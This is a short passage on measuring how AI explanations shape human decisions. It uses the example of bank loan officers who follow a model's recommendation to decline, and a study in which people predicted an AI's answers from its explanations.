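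The bank already has the agreement rate, but it is a poor test of whether officers understand the system's influence. Suppose the explanation reassures officers about the model, and they now decline 80 of every 100 applications when they see a recommendation to decline, up from 70, but still decline 40 without one. Agreement and the system's influence have both risen by 10 points, but the bank can't tell from the agreement rate whether the officers know this or whether the extra refusals were right.

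Officers may also remember perfectly how the model works and still misjudge how it affects their decisions. In the same meal experiments, another group had to predict the AI's answers from its explanations, and was right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. These equal scores did not show that one kind would leave people much worse at catching the AI's errors when they made their own decisions. Likewise, an officer could get full marks in a quiz on the scorecard and still believe that the system changes 5 of her decisions in 100.
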